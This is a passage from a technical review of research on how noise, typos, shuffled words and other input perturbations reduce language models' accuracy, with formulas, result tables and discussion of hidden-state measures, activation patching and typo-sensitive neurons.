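A range of 0 to 2 gives an average of one insertion if every number in it is equally likely. At that average, irregular insertion does considerably more harm than regular insertion. At an average of two, it does no more harm than regular insertion, perhaps because accuracy is already so low.

Regular noise can still be harmful. An asterisk repeated after every character follows as simple a pattern as one repeated invisible character, but it did far more harm, about as much as the 256 invisible characters. The asterisk has meanings of its own, including multiplication, which could be particularly confusing in an arithmetic problem.

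### Detecting noise and removing it

The learnability test and these experiments involve different kinds of recognition, although neither paper draws the distinction. In the learnability test, training changes the model's weights until it can detect that a text has been altered. It doesn't have to recover the original text. A model that receives a noisy problem in a prompt has fixed weights and has to recover the problem's meaning. It can do this more easily if the noise follows a pattern that it can ignore. This second kind of recognition should reduce harm, even if more learnable perturbations tend to do more harm.

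Zhuo and colleagues' results show how much detection and removal can differ. They gave Qwen3-30B an example of a noisy problem and its clean version, then had the model sort its own responses to new problems by whether it had written out a clean version before solving them. The figures are approximate because they rely on the model's own sorting.

| Insertions after each visible character | Attempted a clean version (%) | Wrote a correct clean version (%) | Solved the problem (%) |
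|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 78.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 20.0 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 5.6 | 8.5 |

In nearly every response, the model tried to remove the noise, so failure to detect it cannot explain the fall in accuracy. The model usually could not recover the text when there were two or three insertions.

Llama-3.1-70B shows the same gap with a single insertion. Without help, it solved 10.0% of the problems and wrote a correct clean version of 0.2%. Researchers then added a note to the prompt that the text contained meaningless invisible characters, with an instruction to remove them. This gave the model the information that a detector would provide, but correct clean versions rose only to 2.6% and accuracy to 16.2%. One worked example showing how to remove the noise helped much more, raising correct clean versions to 50.9% and accuracy to 50.8%.

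These results suggest a narrower role for learnability. A perturbation must affect a model's internal state before the model can detect it or change its answer because of it. Perturbations that affect this state strongly may therefore tend to score high on learnability and low on robustness. But detection requires only some consistent difference between clean and perturbed text, while the harm depends on whether the model can still recover the information needed for the task.

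More exposure to the noise within a prompt doesn't necessarily help with that recovery. Zhuo and colleagues placed an irrelevant story about an arcade game before each problem and inserted one invisible character after every character of both. The longest story lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2%, while the same story without the noise lowered it by less than one point. If the model had worked out a rule for skipping the inserted characters, the extra text should have done little harm. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that the model probably recovers the meaning gradually as it processes the text, and that this becomes less reliable as the noisy text gets longer.

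## How perturbations change a model's internal representations

When Qwen3-30B failed to recover arithmetic problems from invisible characters, the processing went wrong inside the model, somewhere between the altered tokens and the answer. The fifth candidate explanation is that some perturbations may do more harm than others because they disturb different features of the hidden states, and because later layers repair only some of these disturbances.

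A model computes its output from its hidden states, so any perturbation that harms the output must also change those states. Explaining the harm by internal change is therefore informative only if researchers can identify which change causes the harm and if harmful perturbations produce more of that change than harmless ones do.

### Three measures of internal change

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measure how far a perturbation turns a model's hidden states away from their clean direction. At each layer $l$, they average the hidden states of all tokens in the clean text to get a vector $a_l$, and do the same for the perturbed text to get $b_l$. The cosine divergence at that layer is

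$$1 - \cos(a_l, b_l) = 1 - \frac{a_l \cdot b_l}{\|a_l\|\,\|b_l\|}.$$

Suppose the clean average is (3, 4) and the perturbed average is (4, 3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the divergence is 0.04. If the perturbed average were (6, 8), the divergence would be 0, because only the vector's length would have changed, not its direction. Averaging over tokens also hides some changes. For example, if two tokens exchanged their hidden states, the average would stay the same.

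Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of hidden states. Let $A$ be a matrix with one row per token of the clean text and $B$ the matching matrix for the perturbed text, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|A^{\top}B\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It is high when tokens with similar hidden states in the clean text also have similar hidden states in the perturbed text. If a perturbation rotated every hidden state by the same angle, CKA would remain 1 while cosine divergence rose.

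Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the hidden states vary in. For each of $N$ hidden states, the estimator takes the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest, and calculates

$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}.$$

If every point's second-nearest neighbour is 10% further away than its nearest, $d$ is about 10. If it is 5% further away, $d$ is about 20, because neighbours lie at more similar distances when points can spread out in more directions.

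### Shifted positions and CKA

Chan and colleagues found that CKA in GPT-2 fell most under character substitution and keyboard typos, and least under token shuffling. This roughly matches how much each perturbation changed the generated text, so the perturbations that disturb the hidden states most also appear to do the most harm.

The comparison has a serious confound, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge. CKA matches tokens by position. If a typo splits one token into three, every later token moves two places along, and CKA compares the hidden states of different words. The CKA score would then fall even if the model represented every correctly spelt word exactly as before. Token substitution and shuffling avoid this shift because they keep the number of tokens fixed.

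Apart from repair, shuffling a window of tokens also has the advantage of leaving more hidden states unchanged than random replacement does. In GPT-2, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so all tokens before the shuffled window keep the same hidden states. If the window covers 30% of a passage and its location is random, about 35% of the tokens come before it on average. When 30% of tokens are random replacements, the first replacement comes after only two or three tokens on average.

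At higher perturbation rates, character substitution and typos lowered intrinsic dimension in early layers, while token substitution raised it more than any other perturbation did. This may be because random tokens come from the whole vocabulary, whereas misspelled words break into many of the same short fragments. Both kinds of perturbation are harmful, so neither a rise nor a fall in intrinsic dimension is by itself a sign of harm.

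The change in intrinsic dimension doesn't track harm across models either. With 30% of tokens replaced, intrinsic dimension changed more in GPT-2 models than in Qwen2.5 models, but NLL rose by 0.86 nats less in the GPT-2 models. The NLL comparison is approximate because the models use different tokenisers.

### Word order and depth

Earlier research on word order avoided the problem of shifted positions. Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, moved words around in sentences and then put the resulting hidden states back in the original order before comparing them. For a sentence of $T$ words and hidden states of $d$ numbers, their measure is

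$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\|Z - P^{-1}\tilde{Z}\|_F}{\sqrt{Td}},$$

where $Z$ and $\tilde{Z}$ are the standardised clean and perturbed states and $P^{-1}$ undoes the reordering. A value near $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, means that the perturbed states are about as far from the clean ones as random vectors would be.

In BERT, shuffling single words or small groups of words distorted the hidden states from the early layers onwards. Shuffling larger groups, which keeps more words next to their original neighbours, distorted them only in later layers. Early layers therefore seem to combine nearby words, while later layers seem to combine longer stretches of text.

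Grammar mattered as well as distance. Swapping two whole phrases distorted the states less than swapping two stretches of the same length that were not phrases. Swapping neighbouring words distorted them more when the words belonged to different phrases. In "How many hearts does an octopus have?", swapping "does" and "an" should therefore cause more distortion than swapping "an" and "octopus", which form a phrase. Untrained models did not show these patterns, so the sensitivity comes from training rather than the architecture.

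Alleman and colleagues also tested what information the distortion affected. They trained simple classifiers to predict grammatical properties from the clean hidden states, then applied those classifiers to the perturbed states. Greater distortion was only weakly related to errors about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, but consistently related to errors about the structure of the whole sentence. The same amount of internal change can therefore be harmless for one task and damaging for another.

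Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, examined how paraphrasing and scrambling sentences affect the similarity between models' internal representations. They compared 16 models in pairs. For each model, they calculated the distance between the hidden states of every two sentences in a set, then correlated one model's distances with the other's. In the perturbed conditions, one model received altered sentences while the other received the originals.

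| Sentences given to the second model | Correlation between models |
|---|---|
| Intact | 0.47 |
| Paraphrased | 0.44 |
| Words scrambled | 0.22 |
| Content words only, scrambled | 0.21 |

The layer-by-layer results matter more for the question of harm than these figures do. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals nearly as well as intact sentences did, and better than paraphrases. In later layers, the paraphrases moved closer to the intact sentences, while the scrambled ones fell further behind through the middle of the network. We would expect this pattern if models repair differences in wording but not disrupted word order. The size of the initial disturbance is therefore a poor guide to the size of the final one.

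However, Wu and Khosla measured similarity between models, not accuracy on any task. A model could represent a scrambled sentence differently from other models and still answer a question about it correctly.

Their other tests show that representations can stay similar when a sentence's meaning changes. Swapping the roles in "The president advised the doctor" hardly lowered the correlation, but edits such as changing "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle" lowered it from 0.43 to 0.18. If hidden states barely encode who did what to whom, a model may give the same answer after a swap that should change the answer, as Pham and colleagues' models often did.

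### Chosen and random substitutions

Chan and colleagues compared random token substitutions with substitutions chosen to raise the model's loss (negative log-likelihood, or NLL). They replaced tokens at the same positions in both versions of a passage, so the versions differed only in the replacement tokens.

| GPT-2, share of tokens selected | NLL, random | NLL, chosen | Output divergence, random | Output divergence, chosen |
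|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.81 | 5.38 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 8.52 | 11.03 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The chosen substitutions did more harm by both measures in all six models tested. The rise in NLL is partly a result of the search, which maximises NLL. Output divergence also rose, but less sharply.

A simple approximation shows why the choice of token matters. Let $\delta$ be the change in a token's input vector and $g$ the gradient, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For a small change,

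$$\Delta\text{loss} \approx g \cdot \delta = \|g\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If $g$ is (2, 0), moving the input by (0, 1) leaves the loss almost unchanged, and moving it by (1, 0) raises it by about 2. The two moves have the same length but different directions. A perturbation can therefore do more harm than another of equal size if it moves the hidden states along directions to which the output is sensitive.

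The experiment matches perturbations only by the number of tokens edited. In GPT-2, the chosen tokens lowered CKA more and raised intrinsic dimension more than the random ones did, but they may also have moved the input vectors further. A stricter test would move the input vectors the same distance in both cases and vary only the direction.

### Divergence that shrinks and divergence that grows

Labiosa and colleagues traced perturbations through every layer of five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, mainly on GSM8K arithmetic problems. The perturbations were typos, errors typical of optical character recognition (OCR), altered spacing, swapped upper and lower case, speech-like misspellings, and homophones such as "their" for "there".

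They found two patterns. In Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2-9B, divergence is large at the start and later layers remove part of it. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it starts small and grows towards the output. The table gives the percentage of the initial divergence that has disappeared by the last layer.

| Perturbation | Rate | Phi-3.5 | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
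| Typos | 5% of characters | 39.5 | 34.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| OCR errors | 5% of characters | 60.0 | 35.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Spacing | 10% of characters | 43.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Swapped case | 10% of characters | 47.5 | 36.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speech-like errors | 10% of characters | 34.5 | 21.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Homophones | 20% of words | 56.5 | 51.5 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 39.8 |

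Homophones are the only perturbation whose divergence shrinks substantially in all five models. A homophone is a correctly spelt word, and the context usually makes the intended word obvious, so models may correct it more easily than a string of unfamiliar fragments. If shrinking divergence means the model is correcting the input, homophones should do less harm, relative to their initial disturbance, than the other perturbations. Labiosa and colleagues don't relate the percentages to the accuracy lost under each perturbation, so they don't test this prediction.

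A comparison of two models casts doubt on whether larger internal changes mean more harm. With three further kinds of character error, cosine divergence at the last layer was about four to five times as high in Llama-3-8B (0.066–0.105) as in Phi-3.5 (0.016–0.023). Yet Llama-3-8B still solved 87–90% of the problems it had solved without errors, while Phi-3.5 solved only 60–72%. Cosine divergence may have a different scale in each model, in which case it can't be used to rank harm across models.

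In both Qwen2.5 and Llama models, the ratio of divergence in the deepest third of the layers to divergence in the shallowest third rose with model size. It increased from 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion in Qwen2.5, and from 2.08 at 1 billion to 5.29 at 8 billion in Llama. Larger models usually tolerate typos better, so greater divergence towards the output does not necessarily indicate damage. The ratio can also rise because early divergence falls.

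Within a single model, divergence is somewhat more informative. Labiosa and colleagues compared problems the model failed because of a perturbation with problems it still solved. In the first 15 layers of Phi-3.5, the two groups had nearly the same divergence under most perturbations. In the deepest layers, divergence was 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations higher for the failed problems, and about 0.9 higher for homophones. A gap of 0.5 is modest. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a random failed problem has higher divergence than a random solved one about 64% of the time.

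The divergence curve also had nearly the same shape for arithmetic, academic questions and a set of harder reasoning tasks in the two models tested on all three. The harm from a perturbation can depend heavily on the task, so the curve's shape alone can't explain the harm.

### Restoring clean states

Activation patching tests whether a change in an internal representation affects the model's output, which measures of divergence cannot show. The experimenter runs the model on the clean text and saves an internal value, then runs the model on the perturbed text and replaces the corresponding value with the saved one. If the output recovers, the value carries information that the output depends on.

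Chan and colleagues patched single attention heads in GPT-2. An attention head is a component that passes information from some tokens to others, and GPT-2 has 12 in each of its 12 layers. For an output measure $O$, such as NLL, recovery is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{O_{\text{patched}} - O_{\text{perturbed}}}{O_{\text{clean}} - O_{\text{perturbed}}} \times 100\%.$$

For example, if NLL is 3.9 on clean text, 8.6 on perturbed text and 8.1 after patching one head, the recovery is 0.5/4.7, or about 11%. Chan and colleagues then correlated recovery with four scores that describe what a head does. The table gives the correlations for NLL at a rate of 30%.

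| Score | Behaviour it measures | Token substitution | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | attends to the token just before | 0.147 | −0.011 |
| Duplicate | attends to an earlier copy of the same token | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| Induction | attends to the token that followed the earlier copy | −0.153 | −0.017 |
| Copying | makes the token it attends to more likely as output | 0.736 | 0.603 |

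Restoring heads with high copying scores tended to help most. The correlations remained positive, at 0.733 and 0.505, after Chan and colleagues averaged the results for each head and accounted for its layer and the size of its weights. They caution that these heads may simply influence the output more in general. Because the copying score predicts recovery under both perturbations, it doesn't obviously explain why one does more harm.

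The perturbations differed more in how they changed attention. Under shuffling, the change in how widely a head spread its attention correlated at −0.670 with the head's previous-token score and 0.609 with its induction score. Under character substitution, the correlations were weaker, at −0.217 and 0.271. Shuffling therefore affects heads more selectively according to their function, which fits the idea that different perturbations disturb different features. But character substitution changes the output more, so a more selective disturbance is not necessarily more harmful.

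Labiosa and colleagues patched whole layers and counted how many previously failed arithmetic problems the model then solved. As a check, they also patched all layers at once, which should restore nearly every answer. This restored 100% in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3-8B, but only 60–67% in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65% in Mistral-7B. They treat only the Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B results as reliable. The paper does not explain how they matched token positions when a perturbation changed the number of tokens, and mismatched positions may be one reason for the lower rates in the other three models.

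Patching worked best in layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and in layer 1 of Llama-3-8B. Across layers, the correlation between divergence and patching recovery was −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3-8B, so patching generally helped less in layers that changed more. Because neighbouring layers resemble each other, Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each correlation rests on only three to five independent observations.

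Part of this mismatch probably arises because each token a model generates draws on the prompt's hidden states at every layer. Restoring the whole prompt at layer 1 gives all later layers clean states to work from, while restoring it at layer 20 still leaves new tokens drawing on perturbed states in the earlier layers. An early patch therefore repairs more of the computation, regardless of where the largest change appears. In Llama-3-8B, the largest change appears late because earlier changes accumulate.

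This account fits Phi-3.5 less well. Labiosa and colleagues describe its divergence as largest at the start, where patching also worked best, so the two should correlate positively. The correlation is instead −0.88, which suggests that divergence had already dropped by layers 1 to 8 and then rose again, a more complicated pattern than they describe.

### Attempts at repair

Labiosa and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by training adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, on perturbed problems with clean solutions. Most adapters covered about five neighbouring layers. The table shows how many percentage points the adapters added to accuracy on perturbed problems.

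| Model | Layers 0–4 | Layers 5–9 | Layers 15–19 | Deepest layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −3.5 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −4.0 | −3.4 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | −2.7 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Nearly all of the adapters made the models worse. The proposed reason is that an adapter changes the input to every later layer, even on clean text, and so disrupts computations that were working. On clean problems, adapters in early layers changed the later hidden states most, which supports this explanation. Adapting all layers also lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8 to 14 points.

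Labiosa and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the layers identified by divergence or patching are the worst places for an adapter. In Phi-3.5, where patching worked best in layers 1–8, adapters in layers 0–4 and 5–9 did much less harm than one in layers 10–14, which lowered the score by 5.3 points. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, adapters did the least harm in deep layers, where divergence is greatest. On multiple-choice questions, where the model writes only a short answer, most adapters had almost no effect.

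An earlier version of the experiment had seemed to show a successful repair. One adapter raised Phi-3.5's accuracy by 7.3 points with a 100-token limit on responses but lowered it by 3.5 points with a 512-token limit. Many solutions were marked wrong under the shorter limit because they were cut off before the final answer, which favoured adapters that made the model write less.

### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

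If a model repairs misspelt words, some of its components should be responsible. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for these components in ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". Each model's test included only items it answered correctly without typos.

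The researchers inserted a random letter or digit into an important word of the definition, turning "young" into "youneg", for example. The typo splits the word into two tokens, so they also made a control version with the correct spelling split into two tokens, "y" and "oung". A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes for each token between its two main steps of processing. Each neuron's score was

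$$\Delta = s_{\text{typo}} - \max(s_{\text{clean}}, s_{\text{split}}),$$

where $s$ is its average activation in each condition. A high score means that the neuron responds to the misspelling itself and not just to the extra token. Tsuji and colleagues labelled the top 0.5% as typo neurons. All the models had many of them in the middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in early layers, and the other two families had many in late ones.

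They then set the typo neurons to zero and retested the model. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random neurons. Accuracy on clean definitions was 1.00 before they zeroed any neurons, because of how they had selected the items.

| Model | Clean, random neurons removed | Clean, typo neurons removed | Misspelt, none removed | Misspelt, random neurons removed | Misspelt, typo neurons removed |
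|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Typo neurons matter more than random ones, but they are not specialised for correcting misspellings. Removing them reduced accuracy on clean definitions more than on misspelt ones in six of the ten models, and equally in one. The other three, all Qwen models, lost more on misspelt definitions. If the neurons only corrected misspellings, removing them would barely change clean accuracy. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that they also process general features of grammar and word structure.

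The results for attention heads are less consistent. Tsuji and colleagues scored heads by how much a typo changed the spread of their attention, and found that the top-scoring heads mostly attended more widely in response. Removing the top 1.5% of heads lowered Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on misspelt definitions from 0.92 to 0.41, while removing random heads lowered it to 0.88. In Gemma 2 27B, removing random heads had the larger effect, lowering accuracy from 0.95 to 0.33, compared with 0.67 for the top-scoring heads. They ran each experiment once, so a single important head among the random ones could explain the Gemma result.

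A component can respond to a typo because it repairs the word or because the typo has disrupted its normal work, and Tsuji and colleagues state that their method can't distinguish the two. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, they judged that one head normally recognises sentence boundaries and that the typo had disrupted it. They also compared items that a model still answered correctly despite a typo with items that it got wrong. In the Gemma 2 models, the correct items had more typo neurons in the early middle layers, and in the two larger models, the incorrect items had more in the early layers. This hints at where repair takes place, but the comparison used only 100 items of each kind.

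### From description to explanation

These findings mostly describe how unequal harm appears inside a model, without explaining it. Perturbations change the hidden states in different ways, and some of these changes fade while others grow. But lost information, unfamiliar text and broken-up words would all have to act through the hidden states, so an internal difference between two perturbations is compatible with every other candidate explanation. None of the patching or removal experiments tests whether such a difference accounts for the gap in accuracy between two perturbations.

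Such a test could use two perturbations that alter the same share of words but differ in harm, such as the typos and shuffled letters that Zhuo and colleagues applied to arithmetic problems. Researchers would first need to find a feature that typos disturb more than shuffled letters do, perhaps in the hidden state at the last token of each word, which would avoid the problem of shifted positions. Restoring that feature alone should then bring the two accuracies closer. Restoring an unrelated feature of the same size should not, and adding the disturbance to a clean problem should reproduce the harm.

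Even a successful patch would not show that the model failed to make a repair it could have made, because the patch copies information from the clean text. If a perturbation deletes "doctor" from "The doctor is late", restoring the clean states gives the model information it could not have recovered on its own. A correction could show such a failure only if it used nothing but the perturbed text. The adapters that Labiosa and colleagues trained meet this condition, but the best of them raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.
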